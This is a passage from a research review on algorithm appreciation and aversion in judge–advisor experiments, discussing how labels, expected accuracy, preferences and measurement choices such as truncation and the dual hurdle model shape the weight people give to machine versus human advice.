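The slope is how much the weight of advice rises for each extra point of expected accuracy. The remainder is the difference in weight between the human and machine labels when people expect both advisors to be equally accurate. If expected accuracy fully explains the label's effect, the remainder is zero.

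No single experiment provides all the numbers needed, but figures from different experiments allow a rough estimate. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, people who thought an AI was 20 percentage points more accurate gave its advice about 0.07 more weight. In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, a 20-point difference in actual accuracy corresponded to about 0.06 more weight. At those rates, expectations would fully explain a label difference of 0.15 only if people expected the algorithm to be right 43 to 50 percentage points more often than other participants, which seems too large a gap. A more believable gap of 20 points would explain 0.06 or 0.07 of the difference, leaving 0.08 or 0.09 unexplained.

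There are good reasons not to take this remainder at face value. People report their expectations imprecisely, which makes the slope look shallower than it is and inflates the remainder. The percentages come from tasks with right and wrong answers, whereas errors in guessing someone's weight vary in size. Descriptions may also affect people more strongly than experience does. Calling a human advisor an expert adds 0.11 in the meta-analysis, which at Kovach's rate would equal the effect of more than 30 points of accuracy, but we wouldn't conclude from this that people use a different process for experts.

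In theory, a judge who expected the algorithm to be only a little more accurate than a person would produce the whole of Logg and colleagues' first label difference. By the best-weight formula with independent errors, a judge should give a weight of 0.30 to an advisor whose errors are about 1.5 times as widely spread as the judge's own, and 0.45 to one whose errors are 1.1 times as widely spread. People do not follow the formula very closely, however, so we cannot infer what they actually expected from the weights they gave.

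There is therefore good evidence for the direction of expected accuracy's effect, but the size of the effect is unproven. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how competent participants thought the AI was, but they recommend doing so. Participants should be asked after they read the label but before they see the advice, so that having followed the advice cannot influence their answers.

### Showing people the advisor's record

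Another way to equalise expectations is to let people see how accurate the advisor is. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (2026), aimed to reduce algorithm aversion but found none. In two preregistered studies, they gave participants identical advice and feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, which is supposed to put people off algorithms. Participants still discounted the advice less when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when it was labelled as a human's.

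Darrah and colleagues had hoped that "hybrid" advice, from a human and an algorithm together, would be more acceptable than an algorithm's alone. Participants gave it no more weight than the algorithm's advice, however the researchers described the combination, but they discounted it less than purely human advice. A judge who thought carefully about accuracy might have given the hybrid the most weight, since two sources can correct each other's errors. Darrah and colleagues conclude that people discount advice less if they believe an algorithm had any part in it. Participants seem to have taken the algorithm's involvement as a sign of quality rather than working out how accurate the combined advice would be.

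The five experiments in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) also showed that people mostly follow an algorithm's advice more than identical human advice. The size of the effect depended on whether, and in what form, participants saw the source's past accuracy, but showing it did not generally turn appreciation into aversion in either set of experiments.

People keep much of their prior belief about an advisor after seeing only a short record, so a difference between labels that remains after feedback is not yet evidence that they process the two kinds of advice differently. Suppose a judge expects an algorithm to be right 80% of the time and a person 65%, and holds each belief as firmly as if it rested on 20 earlier answers. Both advisors then get 7 out of 10 right. The judge should now expect (16 + 7) ÷ 30 = 77% from the algorithm and (13 + 7) ÷ 30 = 67% from the person.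 The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10, and after 100 answers at the same rate it would be 2.5, but few judge–advisor experiments go on that long.

People may also learn more readily from an adviser's track record under one label than under the other. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a helpful track record made the language model more persuasive but did not make human persuaders more persuasive. If the messages had been identical, this would be a good candidate for a difference in kind between how people take advice from machines and from humans. But the model argued at much greater length, and a consistent style may make it easier to carry over an impression from one conversation to the next.

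Even a remainder that survived a long record might not be bias. People might expect a machine to be no more accurate than a person but to make different mistakes from their own. If a judge's errors have a spread of 10 and an advisor's have a spread of 12.5, the best weight on the advice is 0.39 when their errors are independent and 0.29 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might between two people fooled by the same photograph. A judge who expected independent errors from the machine and correlated errors from the other person would be right to give the machine 0.10 more weight, which is about the label difference that Kumar and colleagues found. Whether anyone reasons this way is unknown, but researchers could find out by asking participants how often they expect each advisor to be wrong in the same direction as themselves.

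## Preferring an advisor and following its advice

Label experiments measure how far people move towards advice. Many other studies ask people to choose between a machine and a person, or to rate how good or trustworthy each is. Researchers cite all three kinds of result in the debate about whether people like or dislike algorithms, but someone can favour a machine by one measure and not by another.

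People only have to think one advisor is slightly better than another to choose it. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the judge believes a colleague's errors have the same standard deviation and a machine's have a standard deviation of 9. The judge should choose the machine every time. But if the errors are independent, the best weights are 0.55 for the machine's advice and 0.5 for the colleague's. If everyone shared this judge's beliefs and acted on them, 100% would prefer the machine, but the label difference would be only 0.05.

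Ratings are further removed from behaviour and are a poor substitute for weight of advice, because how highly people rate advice doesn't always match how much they use it. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) paid people for accurate guesses and found that advice influenced the guesses regardless of what people believed about its quality. Beliefs about quality must matter sometimes, though, since the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found a higher average weight when the advisor was described as an expert.

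People's preferences can also depend on what they want an advisor for. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice from several AI advisors preferred one that shared their reasoning 10.1 percentage points more often than one that recommended the decisions they favoured. When they later selected advisors for new tasks, the gap shrank by 9.7 points and almost disappeared.

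### Choosing an algorithm over a stranger or oneself

Logg and colleagues measured both which advisor people chose and how much weight they gave to advice. In their body-weight experiment, where the human advisor was labelled "another participant", a third group of 52 people chose whether to see advice from that participant or from an algorithm, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. So algorithm appreciation does not depend on people seeing only one of the two labels, at least for a task like this one.

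In the airline-passenger experiment, 403 people could earn up to $1 for accurately estimating a US state's rank. Before estimating, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus. One group chose between a statistical model and another participant, and the other chose between the model and themselves.

| What people chose between | Share choosing the algorithm or model |
|---|---|
| Advice from an algorithm or from another participant | 75% |
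| A model's estimate or another participant's | 88% |
| A model's estimate or their own | 66% |

A third of people rejected the model when the alternative was their own estimate (last row), compared with only 12% when it was a stranger's. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimate (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). More people rejected the model in the second group because they thought better of the alternative, so the last row alone is not evidence that a third of people are averse to algorithms.

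Logg and colleagues did not include a choice between one's own estimate and a stranger's, which would have helped separate self-preference from aversion to machines. A single weight of advice also mixes the two, because it measures how far judges move from their own first estimate toward the advice. Comparing the weight of advice across source labels largely avoids this problem.

A person who must choose between the model's estimate and their own, and wants the smallest squared error, should choose the model if its errors have a smaller spread than theirs. By the formula for the best weight, this is also exactly when the model should get a weight above 0.5. Two-thirds of participants therefore chose as if the model should get more than half the weight, yet in the label experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave algorithms average weights of only 0.37 to 0.50.

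The flattering description of the model or the different tasks may explain some of this gap. But the participants who chose the model had not yet made their own estimate, whereas a judge in a label experiment already has one to defend. Logg and colleagues cite evidence that people follow their intuitive judgements even when they recognise that another answer is more likely to be right. Someone could therefore sincerely prefer an algorithm and still not move far from their own number.

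### Preferences that did not change forecasts

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, compared which advice people preferred with which advice persuaded them in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. Judges preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred hybrid advice to purely human or algorithmic advice in both domains. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Judges responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

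This is some evidence against the idea that labels affect people by changing how accurate they expect the advice to be. If judges preferred algorithms for economics because they expected better forecasts, they should have moved further towards an algorithm's advice on economics. But they may have expected only a small difference in accuracy, which would be enough to decide which advisor they chose but would barely change the weight they gave its advice. Himmelstein (2022) reports in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. If a label changed the weight by 0.10 in the forecasts people revised and had no effect on the rest, the average weight would change by only about 0.05.

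The human advisor in those studies was an expert, and machines had no clear advantage over human experts in the label experiments either. The result is therefore more consistent with Logg and colleagues' comparisons with ordinary participants than it first appears.

In most judge–advisor experiments, people receive advice they did not ask for, which might explain why preferences seem to have so little effect. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two forecasting experiments in which judges had to choose an advisor and then decided whether and how to revise their forecasts. They tended to choose hybrids when these were available, but they revised in the same way whichever source they had chosen. Having hybrids available did not make them more accurate, although Himmelstein had predicted in 2022 that it would.

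Charging judges for advice made them ask for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. They may have saved their requests for questions they were unsure about, where the best weight on advice would be higher. In one of Himmelstein's earlier studies, people chose hybrid advice more often than the alternatives even when seeing it reduced their possible bonus. People will evidently pay for a source they prefer without moving further towards its advice.

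When people choose their own advisor, those who choose a machine and those who choose a human can revise equally even if preference affects the weight they give advice. Suppose everyone gives their preferred advisor a weight of 0.45 and the other one 0.35. Both groups then give their chosen advisor 0.45 and revise equally, although preference adds 0.10 to the weight in each group. To find out whether preference affects weight, researchers also need to measure how much weight people give the advisor they did not choose.

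### How the method changes the conclusion

Two sets of studies can seem to contradict each other because they use different measures. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, examined such a case. In some forecasting tasks, people predict an outcome from several cues, such as a state's income and its number of airports. Studies of these tasks found that people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then preferred human judgement. In time-series tasks, people extend a series of past values, such as share prices, and studies of these tasks found the opposite.

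The cue-based studies asked people which forecasts they preferred, while the time-series studies measured how people used advice. This difference may explain why feedback seemed to work differently in the two kinds of task. When Harvey and De Baets asked for preferences in a time-series task, the results no longer conflicted with those of the cue-based studies. Measuring the use of advice in a cue-based task would complete the comparison.

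The same feedback could seem to lower reliance by one measure and raise it by another. Suppose a judge initially believes that the standard deviation of the errors is 10 for the judge, 10 for another person and 8 for an algorithm. Feedback then changes these estimates to 20, 10 and 11.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred advisor | Algorithm | Person |
| Best weight for the algorithm | 0.61 | 0.77 |
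| Best weight for the person | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the errors are independent, the judge should stop preferring the algorithm but give its advice more weight than before, having learned that their own forecasts are poor. A researcher who recorded only choices would report growing aversion to the algorithm, while one who recorded only the weight given to its advice would report growing reliance on it. The label difference would match the choices in this case, moving from 0.11 in the algorithm's favour to 0.03 in the person's.

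Differences in method do not fully explain the results. Önkal and colleagues' stock forecasters favoured the human expert, as the time-series pattern predicts for people without feedback. Logg and colleagues' participants also worked from a series of past values when they predicted song rankings, but they gave more weight to the algorithm. The human advisors in the two experiments were very different.

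Harvey and De Baets also found that showing people how accurate the two kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effect of feedback. In two further experiments, the forecasts' labels also influenced which ones people chose, so asking people to choose does not reveal a fixed attitude towards algorithms.

### What the meta-analyses measure

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

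The results cover 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists studies of whether hiring software is fair, whether computer-written news is credible and whether people would let a car drive them. It also lists Logg and colleagues' experiments, but most of the studies did not ask anyone to revise an estimate.

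In the label experiment where the weights were 0.45 and 0.30, the difference of 0.15 is a d of 0.42 because people's weights had a standard deviation of about 0.36. With the same standard deviation, a d of 0.27 would be a difference of about 0.10 between labels. But the conversion makes sense only for studies that measured weights. A d of −0.50 for the fairness of a hiring system, for example, doesn't measure how far anyone moved towards advice. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled weights of advice directly, so its average of 0.39 measures how far people moved.

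The effects behind the average of 0.27 also vary widely. The average stays the same with eight outliers removed, and the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for the effect in a new study. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one study in five would find a preference for humans even where the theory predicts a preference for AI.

*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a marketing meta-analysis, reports that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it. Bystanders who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan from a human, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to follow them. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little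 personal relevance.

The two meta-analyses agree more than their main findings suggest. In the first, the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, and in the second, AI did worse when people had to act. But accepting or rejecting a recommendation doesn't measure weight of advice. Someone who rejects a machine's health plan may have preferred their own, and someone who accepts it may have had no plan. Judging a stranger's weight from a photograph also has little bearing on most people's lives, so a human advantage for personal decisions would not contradict Logg and colleagues' findings.

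A third meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and finds mild aversion on average (d = −0.21). It attributes much of the resistance to how researchers study it, and the effects were smaller in more realistic studies. It found the most negative responses to robots, whereas the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. These two large meta-analyses probably disagree about the direction of such a basic comparison because they average quite different things.

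### Better ratings and the same donations

Participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, they rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisors' at 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The 95% interval for the difference in donations between the AI and human advisors (AI minus human) is roughly −£8 to £3, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

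Participants may have rated the AI well partly because it agreed with them. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. With both kinds of advisor, participants who found the advice more agreeable also trusted the advisor more (correlations of 0.22 for the AI and 0.38 for humans). Advice that endorses a plan gives people no reason to change it, so agreement could raise an advisor's ratings while reducing its influence.

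Maier and colleagues recorded an initial preference before each conversation, and the advisor suggested an amount in 142 of them, so they had the data to calculate weights of advice for those conversations. The weights would be hard to interpret, though, because some participants told the advisor their planned amount first, so the advisor's suggestion was not an independent estimate.

### The test of preference and weight

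If people's reliance on machines differs in kind from their reliance on other people, preference for an advisor might predict the weight of advice for one and not the other. Himmelstein and Budescu found that preference did not predict persuasion for human, algorithmic or hybrid advice. Their results are compatible with a difference only in degree, but also with preferences too weak to affect anyone's forecast.

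Logg and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of the test. People who chose the algorithm gave it a weight of 0.52, and people assigned to it gave it 0.50. For the other participant, the weights were 0.41 and 0.35. If 75% of the assigned people would also have chosen the algorithm, and choosing does not itself change the weight, then people assigned to the advisor they did not prefer gave the algorithm 0.44 and the participant 0.33. Preferring the advisor therefore adds 0.08 to the weight in both cases, as we would expect from a difference in degree. But only 13 people chose the participant, and the estimates of this increase are uncertain by about 0.3 for the participant and 0.6 for the algorithm, so the match is mostly luck.

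The donation experiment is weak evidence in the other direction. Trust in a human advisor had a correlation of 0.42 with how much participants thought the advice had changed their minds, compared with 0.17 for trust in the AI. Ratings of the AI varied less, which lowers a correlation, but adjusting for that raises the 0.17 only to about 0.22. However, the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the 45 pairs of correlations that Maier and colleagues compared, and the changes of mind were self-reported. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, so any real difference could come from the conversations rather than from how people treat machines.

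To test this properly, researchers would ask people which advisor they prefer and then assign one at random, with identical advice under both labels. They could then compare how much preference adds to the weight people give each advisor. The experiment would need about 1,600 people to detect a 0.10 difference between the two effects of preference with 80% power, if individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.36, each person makes one judgement, and half prefer each advisor. It would need more if most people prefer the algorithm, as most participants did when Logg and colleagues let them choose.

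## Ignoring, averaging or adopting advice

Label experiments mostly compare average weights, but groups with the same average can behave very differently. A group that fully adopts a machine's advice on 40% of questions and ignores it on the rest has an average weight of 0.40, the same as a group that always moves 40% of the way towards the advice.

The difference matters when the advice is wrong. Suppose the truth and everyone's first estimate are 100, and the machine's advice is 120. In the group that adopts or ignores advice, 40% of the answers are 120 and the rest stay at 100. In the group that always compromises, every answer is 108. The mean answer is 108 in both groups, but the root-mean-square error is 12.6 in the first and 8 in the second. Errors of more than 10 occur in 40% of the first group's answers and none of the second's. With a threshold of 5, the error rates are 40% and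 100%.

Adopting a machine's advice whole is automation bias only if the advice is wrong and the other available evidence would have exposed the error. The first group looks more like a case of automation bias because, when these people follow the machine, they use none of their own judgement in the answer. However, if a machine is right half the time, someone who adopts 70% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones also adopts 40% overall, and benefits from doing so.

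In studies of automation bias, people also either decline or adopt advice, partly because the tasks, such as a pilot deciding whether to shut down an engine, allow nothing in between.

### Where the formula breaks down

Researchers calculate the weight of advice by dividing by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. If there is no gap, the weight is undefined, and researchers usually drop the trial. On some questions in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice was the correct answer, so it matched a participant's first answer only when the participant was already right. The researchers removed 16 such trials, or 2%, which is too few to matter much. But an accurate judge and an accurate machine will often agree, so this practice discards more data as both improve.

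When the gap is small, the weight is defined but unstable. A judge who starts at 100, receives advice of 102 and finishes at 105 has a weight of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, though the judge may have changed the estimate for reasons unrelated to the advice. If the advice had been 150, the same change of 5 would have given a weight of 0.1. One such case can distort an average. If 19 weights are 0.3 and the twentieth is 2.5, the mean is 0.41, and the extra 0.11 is as large as some of the label differences in published experiments.

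Researchers often truncate weights by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* justifies the upper limit by arguing that a judge has no reason to give advice more than 100% of the weight, and reports that people overshoot the advice in only about 6% of cases in the literature.

That reasoning works for quantities such as distances but not for probabilities. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that a painting is Baroque, and an advisor with independent evidence says 80%. If both started from even odds, the judge should combine the evidence and end up at about 90%, which is a weight of 2. Truncating the weight to 1 would record this correct answer as simple adoption of the advice.

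Some researchers also calculate the weight from absolute differences. If a judge first estimates 100, is advised 120 and then changes the estimate to 92, this gives a weight of 0.4 instead of −0.4, as if the judge had moved towards the advice. Researchers who use this version have to find and remove such cases separately.

Truncation can introduce its own bias. Suppose a judge means to ignore advice that is 2 units away, but the final answer is equally likely to be 1 unit too low, exactly as intended or 1 unit too high. The weights are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0. After truncation they are 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.17. A judge who means to adopt the advice and makes the same errors averages 0.83 after truncation instead of 1. Truncation therefore shrinks the difference between the two judges' averages from 1 to 0.67. It also turns some errors into weights of exactly 0 or 1, which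 look like deliberate decisions to ignore or adopt the advice.

### Fitted slopes

An alternative is a fitted weight, which is the slope of a single line through all of a judge's answers:

change in estimate = slope × advice distance + error

Suppose a judge changes an estimate by 5 when the advice is 2 away, and by 20 when the advice is 50 away. The weights are 2.5 and 0.4, so the ordinary average is 1.45, or 0.70 if the 2.5 is truncated to 1. The fitted slope is (2 × 5 + 50 × 20) ÷ (2² + 50²) = 0.40, because the question with close advice has almost no influence on it. A question where the advice matches the first estimate adds zero to both sums, so it needs no special treatment. A cruder remedy would be to exclude questions with close advice.

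In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) extend the idea by letting the slope vary with the person, the question and the label, and estimating all of these together. They still found algorithm appreciation when they reanalysed earlier data, so the effect does not depend on averaging ratios. In a related analysis, Rebholz (2023) found that laypeople in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, while experts gave advice about the same weight under either label.

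Fitted slopes deal with the instability, but they are still averages. People who fully adopt 40% of the pieces of advice and ignore the rest have a slope of about 0.40, and so do people who always move 40% of the way toward the advice. On a graph of change against advice distance, the first group's answers lie along two lines, one flat and one with a slope of 1, while the second group's lie along a single line between them. A researcher has to look at the points as well as the slope to distinguish the two groups.

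### Choosing and averaging

In a similar analysis, *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009), Soll and Larrick plotted how often each weight occurred in tasks such as estimating the average salary of a business school's graduates, and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. People sometimes averaged the two estimates and sometimes chose the one they thought was better. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, likewise explains that the meta-analytic average weight of 0.39 does not mean that people consistently move 39% of the way towards the advice.

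Choosing one estimate over the other works well only for a judge who can tell which is better. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their estimates gives a typical error of 7.1. Always picking the estimate closer to the truth would reduce the typical error to 6.0, while picking at random would leave it at 10. To match averaging, the judge has to pick the closer estimate about 89% of the time, assuming that mistakes are equally likely whether the two estimates differ a little or a lot.

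Choosing one estimate also works better when one person is much more accurate than the other. Soll and Larrick modeled how well each strategy performs based on the difference in ability, the judge's chance of detecting it and the amount of information the two estimates share. If the advisor's errors are spread half as widely as the judge's and are independent of them, always choosing the advisor beats simple averaging. But the judge has to choose the advisor on about 92% of questions to do as well as averaging. Soll and Larrick found that people were not sensitive enough to these conditions and often chose one estimate when they should have averaged.

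Bednarik and Schultze object that the model leaves out a third common strategy, the weighted average. When the advisor is that much better, giving the advice a weight of 0.8 works better than either averaging or always choosing the advisor. Their objection is about which strategy is best and does not affect the evidence that people often choose.

### The dual hurdle model

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) describes Himmelstein's dual hurdle model, which separates choosing from averaging by splitting the judge's decision into two stages. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move toward the advice.

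The model gives the three decisions these probabilities:

decline = e^A ÷ (1 + e^A + e^B)

adopt = e^B ÷ (1 + e^A + e^B)

compromise = 1 ÷ (1 + e^A + e^B)

A and B are sums of factors that might affect the decision, such as the label or the advice distance, each multiplied by a coefficient that the researchers estimate. For example, if e^A is 0.8 and e^B is 0.2, the judge declines the advice 40% of the time, adopts it 10% of the time and compromises 50% of the time.

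For judges who compromise, the model draws a weight from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. One equation sets its mean and another sets how closely the weights cluster around it. The same label can therefore have one effect on whether people compromise and a different effect on how far they move when they do. The overall average weight is the probability of adopting the advice, plus the probability of compromising multiplied by the average weight among those who compromise.

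In this invented example, the same label difference of 0.10 arises in two ways.

| | Decline | Compromise | Adopt | Mean weight when compromising | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Machine label, if people adopt more | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Machine label, if people compromise further | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.45 |

When Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the model to Logg and colleagues' data, they found a pattern like the one in the middle row. Algorithm appreciation came from the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt advice labelled as an algorithm's, not from how far they moved when they compromised. This held for both experts and laypeople. Rebholz found no difference in the experts' overall weights, but the two results are compatible, because if experts rarely adopt advice of any kind, a small increase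 in adoption barely changes their average weight.

The model also qualifies the earlier finding that people's preferences for human or algorithmic advice did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed their forecasting data, they found signs of algorithm appreciation that their original analysis had missed. These appeared in the first stage, for forecasts about the more distant future.

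Himmelstein and Budescu point out that people who decline advice altogether lower the average weight a good deal, so a low average does not necessarily mean that everyone is reluctant to revise their estimates. But in data from an experiment on distances between European capitals, they attribute egocentric discounting mainly to the second stage, because people who compromised still favoured their own estimates.

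They call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgement. The weights alone can't establish this, because they measure how far people moved toward the advice, not how hard they thought. Someone might reject advice after checking it carefully, or average the two estimates without thinking.

A weight of exactly 0 also doesn't prove that the judge decided to decline the advice. Suppose a judge guesses 150 pounds, gets advice of 155 and intends to move 5% of the way. That would be 150.25, which the judge rounds to 150. With a gap of 5 pounds and answers in whole pounds, any intended weight of advice below 0.1 looks like declining, and any above 0.9 looks like adopting. With a gap of 50 pounds, the limits are 0.01 and 0.99. Some apparent declining of close advice is therefore rounding, and could come from a judge who chose how far to move without first deciding whether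 to move at all.

### How common each response is

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies. Overall, people compromised most often and adopted advice completely relatively rarely. But responses varied a lot across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

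For example, the average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis could arise if people adopted advice 10% of the time, moved exactly halfway towards it 58% of the time, and declined it 32% of the time. Most judgments would then give the advice either half the weight or none, rather than 0.39.

The low rate of adoption suggests that people seldom treat advice the way Skitka's students often treated their aid's directives. But the judge–advisor method may itself discourage adoption, because people have just committed to an answer. *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) tested whether asking for a first estimate changes how people use advice. Participants estimated the calories in 40 recipes from photographs. One group (196 people) always gave a first estimate, a second (148) gave one for only some recipes, and a third (52)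 never did.

Himmelstein and Budescu predicted the first estimates that people in the second group would have given for the recipes where they had not stated one. They based these predictions on each person's estimates for other recipes and the pattern of answers among people who had estimated everything, then compared them with the final answers. People who had not stated a first estimate gave the advice more weight and showed no tendency to stick to what they would probably have said.

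People in judge–advisor experiments may sometimes decline advice because they were asked to commit to a first estimate. Operators of automated aids rarely have to do that, so they may adopt advice more often than these experiments suggest. But the effect probably depends on the task. Rader and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had given no first estimate pushed their answers away from the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that those people considered their own knowledge more useful for the task than people do when guessing calories.

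### A machine advisor and the missing peaks

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) challenges the idea that people switch between choosing and averaging. Eighty-nine people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display. They marked an estimate on a slider, saw a recommendation on a second slider, answered again and were then shown the correct answer. Each person completed 105 trials, a fifth of which had no recommendation.

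The recommendations were at first within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, then within 10, and finally within 1.5 again. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. The last column gives the best weight according to the formula, assuming that participants' errors followed a bell curve, averaged zero and were independent of the machine's.

| Recommendations | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
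|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Less accurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the inaccurate machine about the right weight on average, but they gave the accurate machine far too little, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial. When the machine's accuracy recovered, their reliance on it recovered only partly. Their final answers were then less accurate than at the start of the experiment, although their first estimates had improved.

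The distribution of truncated weights had peaks at 0 and 1, much like Soll and Larrick's. These peaks were absent from the raw data. Truncation created them by moving the 26% of weights that were below 0 or above 1 to those two values. Love and colleagues attribute the out-of-range weights to the slider, because a small slip with the mouse is enough to push the weight out of range when a recommendation is close to the first estimate. Weights above 1 made up 14.3% of responses when the recommendations were accurate, but 6.9% when they were inaccurate and so usually further from the first estimate.

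This does not invalidate Soll and Larrick's result. Their participants typed numbers, and only 4.6% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Love and colleagues estimate that the peaks at 0 and 1 in the 2009 data together contain roughly 20% of responses, so truncation could account for less than a quarter of them. The slider also makes choosing harder to detect, because someone who means to adopt a recommendation will rarely hit it exactly. The absence of a peak at 1 therefore does not prove that nobody adopted the advice.

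Love and colleagues have stronger evidence from individuals, because each person made enough judgements to analyse separately. They compared three models of how a person's change of estimate depended on advice distance. The fraction of the way that people moved towards the advice was constant in one model, rose with distance in another and fell with distance in the third. The constant fraction fitted best for 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last. It fitted best in both phases for 36 people, and in at least one for 77.

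Love and colleagues conclude that averaging was the most common strategy. Their comparison of three models doesn't fully establish this, because none of the models describes someone who switches between adopting advice and ignoring it. A person who switched at random would, on average, move a constant fraction of the way toward the advice, and would probably be classified as an averager. The evidence that people really averaged comes from graphs of each person's answers, which showed little sign of switching.

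People may well average more in a task like this, where participants made the same kind of judgement repeatedly and could see from the feedback that averaging worked. Most judge–advisor experiments ask a variety of questions and give no feedback. It is unknown whether a machine advisor encourages averaging. Love and colleagues had no group with a human advisor, and they didn't tell participants where the recommendations came from, though most presumably guessed that it was a computer.

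### Whether people use advice, and how far they move

If reliance on machines differs in kind from reliance on people, then people might decline, compromise and adopt in different proportions depending on whether advice is labelled as human or machine, even when they expect both to be equally accurate. The experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues come close to testing this. Between 94 and 147 Americans did each of four tasks, with 32 questions per task. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted a little at random, and appeared next to an icon of a person or a computer. The researchers counted participants as using the advice on a question if they moved their answer slider by at least 3.5% of its length after seeing it.

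| Task | Source most people thought better | Used advice, human label | Used advice, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| City in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Income bracket | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Sarcasm | Person | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

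The label therefore changed the rate of advice use by about 6 percentage points in each task, but it had no detectable effect on how far people moved toward the advice when they used it. A change of this size has a fairly small effect on average weights. If people who use advice move equally far under both labels, raising use from 46.0% to 52.3% would raise an average weight of 0.35 to about 0.40.

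Beliefs about who is better at the task seem to explain much of the difference. In a statistical model of all four tasks, people who rated their kind of advisor one standard deviation higher were more likely to use its advice, by enough to raise a 46% chance to 52%. With those beliefs in the model, the AI label had no significant effect of its own. It may still matter, though, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from slightly negative to large enough to raise a 46% chance to about 57%.

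Vodrahalli and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the task, so using the advice could have changed them. To check, they asked some participants both before and after, and found no systematic shift. The role of beliefs was less consistent in other versions of the experiment. It was similar in the United Kingdom but weaker and uncertain in Asia. When the researchers told people that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, beliefs no longer clearly predicted use of the advice in the expected direction.

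The finding that the label does not affect how far people move is harder to trust. Suppose the AI label persuades some reluctant people to use advice they would otherwise have ignored, and these people move only slightly. They would lower the average movement among users of AI advice, which could hide a tendency for the other users to move further. Comparing only the people who used the advice loses the benefit of random assignment, because the label affects who uses it.

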